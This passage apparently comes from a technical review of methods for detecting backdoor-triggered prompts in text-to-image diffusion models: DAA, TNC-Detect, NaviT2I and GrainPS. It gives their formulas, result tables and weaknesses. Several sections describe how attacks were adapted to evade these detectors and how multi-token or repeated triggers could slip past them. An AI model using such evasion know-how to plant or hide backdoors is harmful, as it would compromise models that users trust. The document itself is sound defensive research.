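$$\text{DAA-I} = \sum_{t \in S}\left(\left\lVert M_L^{t+1} - M_L^{t}\right\rVert_F - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\left\lVert M_i^{t+1} - M_i^{t}\right\rVert_F\right)$$

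Suppose $S$ covers two changes, and the other tokens' maps change by 0.02 on average each time. If the end-of-prompt token's map changes by 0.05 and then by 0.04, the score is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. If a trigger reduces these two changes to 0.01 each, the score is −0.02.

DAA-I flags a prompt if its score is at or below 0.00048. Because this threshold is so close to zero, DAA-I in effect flags prompts whose end-of-prompt token has a map that changes more slowly than the average map. In the five attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, most triggered prompts scored below zero and most benign prompts scored above it.

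The norm measures how much a map changes but not in which direction. A map that gains attention gets the same value as one that loses it at the same rate, so a good DAA-I result does not confirm that attention shifts from the summary to the words.

The best setting started at step 3 and spanned two steps, so the detector needs only the first five of the 50 denoising steps. Wang and colleagues say early steps work better because attention changes most strongly in about the first ten.

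### DAA-S

The tokens' attention maps depend on one another because the attention at each position is divided among all the tokens. The second score, DAA-S, is meant to account for this dependence. It represents the tokens as a network and simulates how a quantity attached to each token would evolve on it.

The program first measures the Frobenius distance $d_{ij}$ between every pair of maps at a given step and converts it into a connection strength:

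$$W_{ij} = \frac{d_{\max} - d_{ij}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

The two most similar maps get a connection of 1 and the two least similar a connection of 0. Each token also has a state $x_i$, which is a single number. With all the states collected in a list $X$, they evolve according to

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = FX + cAX$$

The matrix $F$ has one number $\gamma_i$ per token on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $A$ holds the connections $W_{ij}$ off the diagonal, and on the diagonal it has minus the sum of each token's connections. Written out for one token, the equation is easier to read:

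$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \gamma_i x_i + c\sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i)$$

The first term makes each token's state decay towards zero. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma_i$ to −10 for the end-of-prompt token and −1 for all others, so this term alone would make that token's state decay fastest. The second term pulls each state towards the states of tokens with similar maps. The constant $c$, which they set to 1, controls the strength of this pull.

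Suppose the end-of-prompt token has a state of 1 and is connected only to "cat", which has a state of 3. With a connection strength of 0.5, the end-of-prompt state changes at a rate of −10 × 1 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = −9. If the two tokens' maps were more alike and the connection strength were 1, the rate would be −8.

A standard numerical solver computes the states at successive steps. DAA-S then applies the same rule as DAA-I, using $x_i(t+1) - x_i(t)$ in place of the norms. It starts at step 1, spans five steps, and flags a prompt if the total is at or below 0.0015.

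The maps enter this equation only through $A$, which depends on how similar they are. DAA-S therefore returns to using the similarity between maps, as FTT does, but takes it from individual early steps instead of an average over the whole run.

The paper also proves that the system is stable, meaning that all the states eventually settle at zero. The proof requires only that the $\gamma_i$ are negative and that the matrix $A$ has the form described, so it holds for both benign and triggered prompts. It is therefore not evidence that triggers slow attention down.

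### How well DAA works

Wang and colleagues trained 30 backdoored copies of Stable Diffusion v1.4, six for each of five attacks, with different triggers. They used prompts from four copies per attack to set up the detectors and prompts from the other two to test them. The full dataset has 6,500 triggered prompts, all from successful attacks, and 6,500 benign counterparts without the trigger.

| Attack | DAA-I F1 | DAA-S F1 | DAA-I AUC | DAA-S AUC |
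|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.72% | 98.96% | 0.981 | 0.998 |
| VillanDiffusion | 95.16% | 96.51% | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| IBA | 56.69% | 66.67% | 0.951 | 0.975 |
| EvilEdit | 75.26% | 74.82% | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| BadT2I | 50.00% | 60.47% | 0.604 | 0.613 |
| Average | 74.57% | 79.49% | 0.862 | 0.877 |

DAA-S still detects universal backdoors better than class-specific ones. In the first three rows, the trigger replaces the whole image, and DAA-S separates triggered from benign prompts with an AUC of at least 0.975. The AUC drops to 0.802 for EvilEdit and 0.613 for BadT2I, where the trigger replaces one object. This fits the proposed explanation, because a trigger that leaves the other words in control of their parts of the image is unlikely to stop attention from spreading to them.

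DAA's results on BadT2I are very weak. In a test with equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 66.7%, which is higher than either version of DAA scored. The particular backdoors may partly explain this. The BadT2I models swapped bikes with motorbikes, tigers with zebras, and dogs with cats, while the EvilEdit models made bigger changes, such as a cat into a flamingo or a computer into a plant. If the new object takes up about the same space as the old one, attention may develop in a similar way. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from other differences between the two attacks.

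On IBA, DAA-S, like FTT, has a high AUC but a much lower F1 because its threshold is badly placed. DAA uses one threshold for all attacks and was set up using IBA prompts, whereas FTT's threshold of 2.5 was set without them.

The simulated network in DAA-S raises the average AUC by 0.015 and the average F1 by about five percentage points over DAA-I. The AUC gain depends on $c$, which was set to 1. With $c$ at 5, the average AUC was 0.862, the same as for DAA-I, and with $c$ at 10 it was 0.848. Wang and colleagues chose $c$ by comparing these figures, which come from the same test as the main results, so the choice slightly favours DAA-S. The F1 gain is less sensitive to $c$, since the average stayed between 79% and 82% for every value they tried. Setting $c$ to 5 raised the F1 on IBA to 80.26%.

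Changing how DAA-S measures the distance between maps had a larger effect on individual attacks. Using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, raised the AUC on BadT2I from 0.613 to 0.712 and on EvilEdit from 0.802 to 0.856. However, it lowered the AUC on IBA from 0.975 to 0.834 and the average F1 to 65.51%. Class-specific backdoors may therefore leave more trace in the early maps than standard DAA-S detects, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which distance to use.

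The group's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, VIPL (2025), announced that a journal had accepted the paper, which now covers six attacks. In this version, the average F1 is 79.27% and the average AUC is 0.863. If the AUCs for the other five attacks did not change, the AUC for the sixth is about 0.79.

### What DAA depends on

The choice of token matters a lot. Wang and colleagues repeated the test using the start-of-prompt marker, and then using the average change across all tokens.

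| Token used for the score | DAA-I average AUC | DAA-S average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-prompt token | 0.862 | 0.877 |
| Start marker | 0.669 | 0.643 |
| All tokens | 0.637 | 0.682 |

This comparison is the best evidence that the end-of-prompt token carries a special signal, because a general slowdown of attention would also have shown up in the average of all tokens. However, the comparison doesn't show why the token is special. If the reason has to do with where the user's prompt ends, we would expect a similar table for Rickrolling.

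Longer prompts made detection easier for DAA, but they may make it harder for FTT. For DAA-S, F1 and AUC stayed above 95% in every group of prompt lengths, and both versions of DAA came close to 100% on prompts of more than 60 tokens. Wang and colleagues suspect that a trigger in a long prompt has to exert more influence to overcome the other words. They tested length only on Rickrolling, with triggers that replace the whole prompt. The benefit may not extend to triggers that change a single object, such as a dog into a zebra, because these don't have to overcome the rest of the prompt.

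Detection performance stayed fairly steady when the model used 10, 20, 100 or 200 denoising steps instead of 50, particularly for DAA-S. A backdoored Rickrolling encoder also works in a different model. Detectors set up on Stable Diffusion v1.4 still scored above 80% (DAA-I) and 90% (DAA-S) on v1.5 and on Realistic Vision, a heavily retrained related model.

DAA-S is more sensitive than DAA-I to the choice of steps. On the set-up data, DAA-S had an F1 of 83.46% when it started at step 1 with a span of five, but only 0.10% when it started at step 2 with a span of six. DAA-I had an F1 of around 80% for nearly every combination.

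Wang and colleagues also set up each version on one attack and tested it on all five. The choice of attack made little difference for DAA-I, and BadT2I remained hard to detect in every case. DAA-S reached an average AUC of 0.903 after set-up on either Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, but did worse than DAA-I after set-up on any of the other three. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used therefore can't be sure of choosing a good one for setting up DAA-S.

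The AUC scores in this test show that DAA steps chosen on one attack can suit another. Setting up DAA also requires choosing a threshold, which AUC doesn't depend on, so the scores don't show how many IBA prompts a threshold chosen on Rickrolling would catch. The IBA results above suggest that the threshold is the harder part of the set-up.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of EvilEdit modified to evade DAA. The share of successful attacks fell from 80% to 56%, while the AUC of DAA-S on the successful ones fell only from 0.860 to 0.828. The change made the attack much less reliable but only slightly harder to detect. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because it covers one modification of one attack, and DAA was only moderately good at detecting the original attack.

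### Jumps in the predicted noise

TNC-Detect uses a signal from later in the same computation, the U-Net's prediction of the noise in the current image. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, the tendency of predictions at neighbouring steps to be similar when the prompt is benign. A triggered prompt makes them differ more than usual at certain steps.

The detector belongs to a framework called TNC-Defense, whose other half repairs the model by retraining it at the suspicious steps. For a prompt $p$, with $\hat\epsilon_t(p)$ as the noise predicted at step $t$, the score is the mean squared difference between two neighbouring predictions:

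$$\text{TNC}_t(p) = \text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(p),\ \hat\epsilon_{t-1}(p)\big)$$

The steps count down from 50, when the image is pure noise, to 0, when it is finished. TNC-Detect checks steps 50 to 20, roughly the first 60% of the run, and flags the prompt as soon as any score exceeds the limit for its step.

Checking this many steps creates many chances for a false alarm. If each of 30 steps independently flagged 1% of benign prompts, about 26% of benign prompts would be flagged at least once. Neighbouring steps are not independent in practice, but the limits must still be loose enough to keep false alarms down.

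To set them, the detector's developers ran 500 benign prompts and recorded the mean score $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at every step. The limit is

$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$$

where $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6. It equals 2.5 at the step where benign scores vary most and 6 where they vary least, with the other steps in between. Suppose that benign scores at the most variable step average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002. The limit there is 0.010 + 2.5 × 0.002 = 0.015. If the steadiest step has a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.0005, its limit is 0.004 + 6 × 0.0005 = 0.007. The larger multiplier stops tiny fluctuations at steady steps from raising alarms. On average, this rule worked better than a single multiplier for all steps.

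TNC-Detect therefore needs no triggered prompts to set its limits, whereas DAA's steps and thresholds were chosen using prompts from known attacks. The range of multipliers is still chosen empirically, and the developers had to change it for a different type of model.

The test requires the noise a model predicts for each prompt but not the model's weights, so the access it needs lies between white-box and black-box. The developers intended it for an outside auditor whom a company won't allow to see the weights. The company records the predicted noise and sends the records to the auditor, who does the statistics and has to trust that the records are genuine. A customer with black-box access couldn't run the test.

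### Results on five backdoors

The developers tested TNC-Detect on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 500 triggered and 500 benign prompts for each of five backdoors. The Personalization backdoor in this test used DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new object by retraining it on a few pictures.

| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 96.2% | 1.000 |
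| BadT2I, invisible character | Pasted patch | 93.8% | 0.967 |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | Pasted patch | 91.2% | 0.958 |
| Personalization (DreamBooth) | A dog becomes a particular toy dog | 74.9% | 0.813 |
| EvilEdit | A dog becomes a zebra | 74.4% | 0.804 |
| Average | | 86.1% | 0.908 |

The average accuracy is 11 percentage points higher than the 75.1% of the best earlier detector in the comparison, a method by Zhai and colleagues based on neuron activations. Most of that lead comes from three of the backdoors. The two detectors differ by no more than about 2.5 points on VillanDiffusion and the invisible-character version of BadT2I.

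Dominance explains this pattern less well than it explains the FTT results. Most of an image with a patch still follows the prompt, yet TNC-Detect finds patches almost as reliably as full replacements. It does worse on swapped objects, misjudging about one prompt in four. A patch is foreign to the rest of the scene, so it may cause a more abrupt change in the predicted noise than a zebra in place of a dog. This is a guess from the table, which includes only two kinds of partial change.

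TNC-Detect's high scores on BadT2I do not show that it is better than DAA, because the DAA experiment used object swaps instead of patches, and nobody ran both detectors on the same prompts. The closest comparison is on EvilEdit, where the AUCs are almost identical, at 0.804 for TNC-Detect and 0.802 for DAA-S.

Even that comparison is uneven, because the TNC-Detect test for EvilEdit used triggered prompts about beautiful dogs and benign prompts without dogs. The Personalization test had the same design. Some of a detector's score could therefore come from reacting to dogs. The DAA test ruled this out by deleting only the trigger. A fairer test of TNC-Detect would include benign prompts about ordinary dogs.

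The suspicious steps occur at different times in different attacks. Most came early, but the Personalization backdoor barely disturbed the first steps and had its clearest effect in the middle or later. The developers chose to repair the first 20% of the run for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit and Personalization. DAA stops after five or six steps, or about 10% of the run, so it would miss a disturbance that starts later. TNC-Detect uses a longer window, but it can't clear a benign prompt until that window ends.

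The method's accuracy on BadT2I backdoors stayed above 91% with 20 to 500 denoising steps and with four solvers, the procedures that remove the predicted noise. Accuracy was lower on larger and newer models. It averaged 83.5% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 78.1% on the larger SDXL, with four backdoors each. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium doesn't predict noise in the same way, so the developers compared successive compressed images instead and lowered the multipliers to between 1.5 and 2. With these changes, accuracy was 81.1% on the two BadT2I backdoors, the only ones they tested on that model.

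Detection became much worse when the limits came from one guidance scale and the prompts were run at another, but it recovered when the two scales matched. The guidance scale, which users often adjust, controls how strongly the image follows the prompt and changes the size of the predicted noise. An operator would need a separate set of limits for every scale that users can choose.

The developers also trained a backdoor to keep its noise predictions consistent. The more strongly they trained for consistency, the worse TNC-Detect performed, but image quality also fell sharply, even for benign prompts. A user who checks image quality before adopting a model might well reject one like this.

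### Whether the two signals share a cause

With a trigger, attention to the end-of-prompt token changes less from step to step, while the predicted noise changes more. These opposite effects could have a common origin. The explanation that follows is inference, because nobody has measured both signals in the same runs.

Cross-attention affects the predicted noise, the program removes some of that noise from the image, and the changed image determines the attention at the next step. A disturbance in either the attention or the predicted noise is therefore likely to reach the other. A trigger may commit the model to the attacker's content unusually early. Attention would then shift less from the prompt's summary to individual words, and the predicted noise would jump as the model steers the image towards the target.

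Some evidence fits this account. Both methods detect VillanDiffusion almost perfectly but are mediocre on EvilEdit. Zhai and colleagues found that triggers disturb neuron activations in the early steps too, and *STEDiff* (Pan et al., 2026) describes another detector that uses differences across time steps, with a detection rate of up to 99.8%. But a backdoor that takes over the whole image could easily leave several unrelated traces, so agreement on VillanDiffusion is weak support. The Personalization backdoor also causes late disturbances, which is evidence against explaining every attack by a single early event.

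A direct test would record both signals for the same prompts within a single attack and compare them. If there is a common cause, the EvilEdit prompts that DAA misses should mostly be the ones that TNC-Detect misses, and running both would add little. If they miss different prompts, a defender could catch more triggers by combining the two, but would also get some additional false alarms.

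## Testing the words of a prompt one at a time

Any of the tens of thousands of tokens in a model's dictionary can carry a backdoor, which is why Wang and colleagues called it infeasible to analyse each one. A prompt detector has an easier task because it only needs to check the words in the prompt. Two detectors from 2025 do this. NaviT2I, first called NaviDet, hides one word at a time and measures how much the model's internal activity changes. GrainPS (Fine-grained Prompt Screening) pairs each word with each object in the prompt and checks whether the word distorts the model's internal representation of the object. Neither method assumes that the trigger controls the whole image, and both can identify the suspicious word.

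### Hiding a word and measuring the change

Zhai and colleagues designed NaviT2I after the neuron-coverage experiment showed where trigger dominance fails. In that experiment, they also masked the trigger, or one of its tokens, and compared the effect with that of masking a random token in a benign prompt. They masked a token by replacing it with the padding token that fills unused places at the end of a prompt.

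In all four backdoored models, masking the trigger changed coverage (the share of neurons with activation above a set level) more than masking a token of a benign prompt did. The gap appeared in the first denoising steps and was wider for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion than for BadT2I and EvilEdit. A detector can use this gap without assuming anything about how the rest of the prompt behaves.

Coverage is too crude for detection because it reduces the whole network to one percentage, which stays the same if one neuron rises above the level while another falls below it. When Zhai and colleagues used a prompt's coverage directly as its score, the average AUC over eight backdoors was 0.545, close to guessing. Using the largest change in coverage from masking any one token raised the average to 0.711. NaviT2I instead measures how much each layer changes, which raised it to 0.963.

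### Why the first denoising step is enough

NaviT2I measures these changes only at the first denoising step. Zhai and colleagues support this choice with a theorem about how long the prompt matters. If a model predicts the noise for the same noisy image under two different prompts, the difference between the predictions has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially as the remaining noise decreases.

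Suppose the model can only produce two pictures, one of a dog and one of a cat. At the start, the image is nearly pure noise and could become either, so the prompt determines which. Near the end, the dog is clearly visible, and an ideal model predicts the noise that separates the image from the dog picture, even if the prompt now describes a cat.

The proof assumes that the model has perfectly learned a finite set of images and that every image has at least some minimum probability under every prompt. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly, because they can produce images outside any fixed set, and a prompt about cats makes most images without cats extremely unlikely. The limit becomes looser as the minimum probability gets smaller.

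Even under its assumptions, the theorem only shows that the prompt matters little in late steps. It doesn't show that the first step reveals a large difference, or that a trigger causes a larger one than an ordinary word does. The case for using the first step therefore depends mainly on experiments.

In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues switched prompts partway through a 50-step run. In their examples from BadT2I and Rickrolling, the final image matched the first prompt, even when that prompt had been active for fewer steps. The AUC gradually declined when they measured activations later in the run. Measuring at the first step also takes the least computation, because reaching a later step requires running all the steps before it.

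Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe another detector, NDDL, in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. They trained a model on benign prompts to predict how attention, the compressed image and the predicted noise change from one denoising step to the next. NDDL flags prompts whose changes depart from the prediction. It performed best in steps 16 to 30 and worst in steps 1 to 15. They suggest that the trigger has not yet had enough effect in the early steps.

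These findings are compatible because the two detectors make different comparisons. NaviT2I runs two versions of a prompt from the same starting noise, so any difference in activations comes from the masked word. NDDL follows one prompt and compares it with what is normal for benign prompts. A small early effect may be easy to see in the first comparison but hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between prompts in the second.

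### How NaviT2I scores a prompt

NaviT2I first discards stopwords (very common words such as "a", "on" and "with"). Zhai and colleagues reason that these occur too often in benign text to be useful triggers. For each of the $K$ tokens that remain in a prompt $c$, NaviT2I creates a copy $c_k$ in which only token $k$ is masked. It then runs the first denoising step on the original and on every copy.

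Let $A^{(\ell)}(c)$ be the output of layer $\ell$ for prompt $c$. In a linear layer, a group that includes the attention layers, this output is a table with $N_\ell$ rows and $d_\ell$ columns. NaviT2I takes the average absolute difference between the two tables:

$$\delta^{(\ell)}(c,c_k)=\frac{1}{N_\ell d_\ell}\left\lVert A^{(\ell)}(c)-A^{(\ell)}(c_k)\right\rVert_1$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ stands for the sum of absolute values. A convolutional layer, which processes small neighbourhoods of the image, instead outputs $D_\ell$ channels, each of them a grid of numbers. NaviT2I reduces every channel to its average, $\bar a_d^{(\ell)}$, before comparing:

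$$\delta^{(\ell)}(c,c_k)=\frac{1}{D_\ell}\sum_{d=1}^{D_\ell}\left|\bar a_d^{(\ell)}(c)-\bar a_d^{(\ell)}(c_k)\right|$$

Adding up the results for all layers gives the total change, $\delta_\theta(c,c_k)$. But masking a word like "street" changes what the prompt means, so it should change the activations of a clean model too. NaviT2I therefore divides the total by the distance between the text embeddings $\mathcal T(c)$ and $\mathcal T(c_k)$:

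$$V_k=\frac{\delta_\theta(c,c_k)}{\left\lVert \mathcal T(c)-\mathcal T(c_k)\right\rVert_2}$$

A high $V_k$ means that the activations changed a lot for a given change in the embeddings. The prompt's score compares its highest value with its more ordinary ones:

$$S(c)=\frac{\max(V)}{\operatorname{mean}(V')}$$

Here $V$ is the list of all $K$ values, and $V'$ is the same list without those at or above the 75th percentile.

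An example from the paper is the prompt "mignneko A street sign on city with tall buildings", in which the VillanDiffusion trigger splits into the tokens "mign" and "neko". The following values are invented:

| Token | mign | neko | street | sign | city | tall | buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V_k$ | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The 75th percentile is 1.35, so $V'$ excludes both trigger tokens and has a mean of 0.48. The score is 2.4 / 0.48 = 5. If the prompt had no trigger and the other five values stayed the same, the score would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

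Leaving out only the highest value would keep "neko" in the average and lower the triggered score to 3.2. In practice, the choice made little difference, as the average AUC stayed between 0.960 and 0.963 whether the developers left out nothing, only the maximum, the top quarter or the top half.

To set the threshold, they score a set of benign prompts and calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. NaviT2I flags a prompt if

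$$S(c)>\mu+1.2\,\sigma$$

If benign scores followed a normal distribution, about 11.5% of benign prompts would exceed this threshold. That rate is high for a service where nearly all prompts are benign. A larger multiplier would lower it but would also miss more triggers.

The developers tried multipliers from 1.1 to 1.5. Over this range, accuracy on the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling rose from 89.8% to 93.5%, while accuracy on EvilEdit fell from 73.0% to 66.8%, so no single multiplier is best for both. A higher threshold improves accuracy only by removing false alarms and reduces it only by missing triggers. The lower settings therefore produced many avoidable false alarms in the Rickrolling test, while many triggers in the EvilEdit test scored just above the threshold at those settings.

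The value of 1.2 gave the highest average accuracy over the eight test backdoors, so the threshold does not come entirely from benign prompts. This is a minor advantage, however, because the average was between 88.3% and 89.3% for every multiplier. (The paper prints 77.03% for a multiplier of 1.5, but the eight accuracies in that row average 88.3%.)

### How well NaviT2I works

Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with short descriptions. Each test used 1,000 captions, half of which contained a trigger. For EvilEdit and Personalization, all the captions mentioned the targeted object, so the detector could not succeed just by reacting to the word "cat" or "car".

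| Backdoor | Part of the image that changes | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt version | Everything | 0.999 | 91.2% |
| Rickrolling, style version | Style | 0.998 | 91.8% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | Everything | 0.989 | 94.5% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Everything | 0.999 | 98.9% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 0.970 | 91.4% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | Patch | 0.897 | 79.2% |
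| Personalization, "* car" | One object | 0.998 | 95.6% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | One object | 0.855 | 71.7% |
| Average | | 0.963 | 89.3% |

NaviT2I detects the style version of Rickrolling as reliably as the version that replaces the whole prompt. FTT detects the whole-prompt version well but does no better than guessing on the style version. Personalization and EvilEdit both swap one object, yet their AUCs are far apart, so how much the image changes does not explain the weak results. An EvilEdit trigger consists of two familiar words, and removing "beautiful" or "cat" may have a less unusual effect than removing a made-up token.

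Which layers best reveal a trigger depends on the attack. Using only the first part of the U-Net raised the AUC on EvilEdit to 0.883 but lowered it to 0.759 for the invisible BadT2I character. Using all layers gave the best average over the three attacks in this comparison, so it is a sensible default for a defender who doesn't know the attack.

The developers also tested the same threshold on Stable Diffusion v1.5, mostly with captions from Flickr. Average accuracy was 88.3%, one percentage point lower, but individual results changed more. For the style version of Rickrolling, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 83.3%. The AUC was still 0.996, so the threshold no longer suited the scores. Flickr captions have about 10 tokens to test, compared with about six in MS-COCO. The extra tokens give more chances for one to stand out, which may have raised the scores of benign captions.

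NaviT2I doesn't need cross-attention maps, so it also works on models without a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, uses a diffusion transformer (DiT), a network built from the same kind of layers as language models. On this model, NaviT2I had an AUC of 0.999 and an accuracy of 88.7% for the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling, and an AUC of 0.828 and an accuracy of 74.3% for the style version.

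Li and colleagues later compared NaviT2I with NDDL, using prompts from DiffusionDB. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, NaviT2I's accuracy was 96.3% on BadT2I, 94.8% on EvilEdit and 88.0% on Rickrolling. It was 91.3% on MasqLoRA, an attack that hides a backdoor in a LoRA, and 79.8% on STEBA, whose trigger is the phrase "A Object:". On Stable Diffusion 3.5, its accuracy on Rickrolling was 83.8%.

The EvilEdit result is 23 percentage points higher than in the original test, and the prompts may explain much of the difference. Zhai and colleagues used benign captions that also mentioned cats. Li and colleagues do not describe matching their benign prompts this way, so their test may have been easier.

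Li and colleagues also measured how often NaviT2I identified every token of a trigger. It did so for 96.8% of prompts with one-token triggers, 93.3% of those with Rickrolling's special characters and 81.5% of those with a sentence as the trigger. Masking a Rickrolling trigger greatly changes the text embeddings as well as the activations, so dividing one change by the other could have hidden the trigger. Given the 93.3% rate, the trigger evidently still stands out in most cases.

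Zhai and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector, NaviT2I, but in their tests they could not evade it without making the backdoor unreliable. A backdoor triggered by Bible-style writing worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and went off on 16.3% of benign ones. They also trained a BadT2I backdoor to keep activations steady. Mild training left the attack fully effective but lowered NaviT2I's AUC only from 0.970 to between 0.936 and 0.957. Stronger training lowered it to 0.812, but the backdoor then worked on only 42% of triggered prompts and went off on 13% of benign ones.

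### Pairing each word with an object

GrainPS looks for what Xu and colleagues call semantic misalignment, a mismatch between an object word's true meaning and its keys and values in the cross-attention layers. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar keys and values, because a beautiful cat is still a cat. In a model backdoored with EvilEdit to use "beautiful cat" as the trigger, adding "beautiful" to "cat" makes the keys and values very different.

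The method first uses spaCy, a language-processing program, to label the parts of speech and find the object words. It then pairs every word with every object word. In "a beautiful cat walking among people", the objects are "cat" and "people", so the six words give 12 pairs.

For each pair, GrainPS runs two short texts through the text encoder, one with the pair and one with only the object word. Let $e_{ij}$ be the embeddings of word $i$ together with object $j$, and $e_j$ those of the object alone. With $W_l$ as the weights that produce keys and values in cross-attention layer $l$, the similarity over all $L$ layers is

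$$\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{CA}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{W_l e_{ij}\cdot W_l e_j}{\lVert W_l e_{ij}\rVert\,\lVert W_l e_j\rVert}$$

Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. GrainPS computes all of this from the text, without running any denoising steps.

A low similarity isn't enough to identify a trigger. Xu and colleagues give the example of "motorcycle store", which is far from "store" in a clean model. A threshold low enough to let such pairs through would also miss some triggers.

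GrainPS therefore asks a second model how much the word ought to matter. It gives the same two texts to BERT, a language model that has no part in image generation, and calculates the cosine similarity $\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{BERT}}$ of its two outputs. The final score is

$$\mathrm{SA}=\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{CA}}-\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{BERT}}$$

The attacker has not altered BERT, so a trigger should lower the first similarity without lowering the second. A pair fails if its score is below −0.29. With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

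| Pair and object | Model | $\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{CA}}$ | $\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{BERT}}$ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beautiful cat" and "cat" | Clean | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.05 | Passes |
| "beautiful cat" and "cat" | EvilEdit | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.45 | Fails |
| "beautiful people" and "people" | EvilEdit | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | Passes |
| "motorcycle store" and "store" | Clean | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | Passes |

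In the image model, "motorcycle store" is almost as far from "store" as the triggered "beautiful cat" is from "cat". But "motorcycle store" and "store" are also rather different in BERT, so subtracting their BERT similarity brings the harmless pair back above the threshold.

### Setting the threshold and counting failures

To choose the threshold, Xu and colleagues took 1,000 benign MS-COCO prompts, scored all their pairs and averaged the lowest 5% of the scores. This requires no triggered prompts. The threshold changed little with the number of benign prompts, from −0.291 with 10 to −0.276 with 10,000.

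Some benign pairs will always fail by scoring below the average of the lowest 5%. A prompt with ten words and three objects has 30 pairs, so one failure is weak evidence of a trigger. GrainPS therefore counts the failures for each word. A failed pair counts double if the word and the object are next to each other in the prompt, because neighbouring words normally influence each other more.

The paper describes the final rule as flagging a prompt when a word's count "exceeds" a limit $m$, which it sets to 2. In the example above, "beautiful" fails only with "cat", and because the two are adjacent, the count is exactly 2. Taken literally, the rule would miss this example, which the method was designed around. It would also miss most EvilEdit prompts, yet GrainPS detected about 91% of them, so the program presumably flags a word when its count reaches 2.

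With that reading, one failure is enough for a word next to an object, but a more distant word must fail with at least two objects. A universal trigger usually meets this condition in a prompt with several objects, because it distorts all of them. It could go undetected in a short prompt such as "mignneko a sleeping cat", where "cat" is the only object and is not next to the trigger, so the trigger's count would be 1.

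Xu and colleagues tested GrainPS on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They trained six backdoored models for each of four attacks, with different triggers and targets, and used 300 benign and 300 triggered prompts per model.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.1% | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| VillanDiffusion | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Personalization | 91.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| EvilEdit | 84.0% | 90.6% | 86.9% |
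| Average | 92.1% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

The paper's summary reports precision and recall over 90%, which is true on average but not for every attack. The figures imply that GrainPS wrongly flagged about 17% of benign prompts on EvilEdit, compared with about 1% on Rickrolling. The threshold was the same, so the models or prompts in the EvilEdit test must have produced more low-scoring benign pairs. EvilEdit alters the weights that produce keys and values, which may also slightly disturb the pairs of harmless words.

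GrainPS identifies the word that caused the alarm, so its answer can be checked against the real trigger. When it flags a triggered prompt, it usually finds the real trigger. Its F1 for locating the trigger was 83.6% on EvilEdit and 87.5% on Personalization, only slightly lower than its F1 for detection. On Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, the two scores were identical.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Their baseline figures match the scores for locating triggers, so this comparison probably measures how well the method locates triggers rather than how well it detects prompts that carry them.

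| Attack | Change in F1 without counting | Change in F1 without BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | −0.7 points | −1.1 points |
| VillanDiffusion | −7.0 points | +0.1 points |
| Personalization | −8.0 points | −2.1 points |
| EvilEdit | −9.9 points | −4.2 points |

Without counting, one failed pair was enough to flag a prompt. Counting failures helped more than the BERT correction on three of the four attacks. The correction helped most on EvilEdit and Personalization, where the trigger changes one object and is easiest to confuse with an ordinary adjective.

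### Triggers that no single word carries

Both methods can handle some triggers of more than one word. For NaviT2I, Zhai and colleagues point out that attackers usually require all parts of a trigger to be present, to avoid activating the backdoor by accident. Masking any one part then deactivates the backdoor and produces a large change. This works for "mignneko", whose two tokens stand out from the rest of the prompt.

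NaviT2I works less well as the trigger takes up more of the prompt. Its score compares the most influential token with the others, and if every token is part of the trigger, none of them stands out. If the seven values in the earlier example had all been between 2.0 and 2.4, the score would have been only about 1.1, lower than for the benign prompt. A user who types just "beautiful cat" into an EvilEdit model could also get past the detector, because both tokens are essential to the trigger.

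The sentence "I like this photo." shows part of this weakness, with an AUC of 0.897 compared with 0.970 for the invisible character that produces the same patch. Zhai and colleagues note that the sentence backdoor is also less discreet, because it went off on 7% of benign prompts. But a sentence is easy for an attacker to add to a prompt, and a user might not suspect a backdoor if one image in 14 has an accidental patch.

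Repeating a trigger could cause a different problem for NaviT2I. If a prompt contains two copies and either one can activate the backdoor, masking one leaves the other in place, so the activations may change very little. GrainPS would be less affected because it tests each word in a separate pair.

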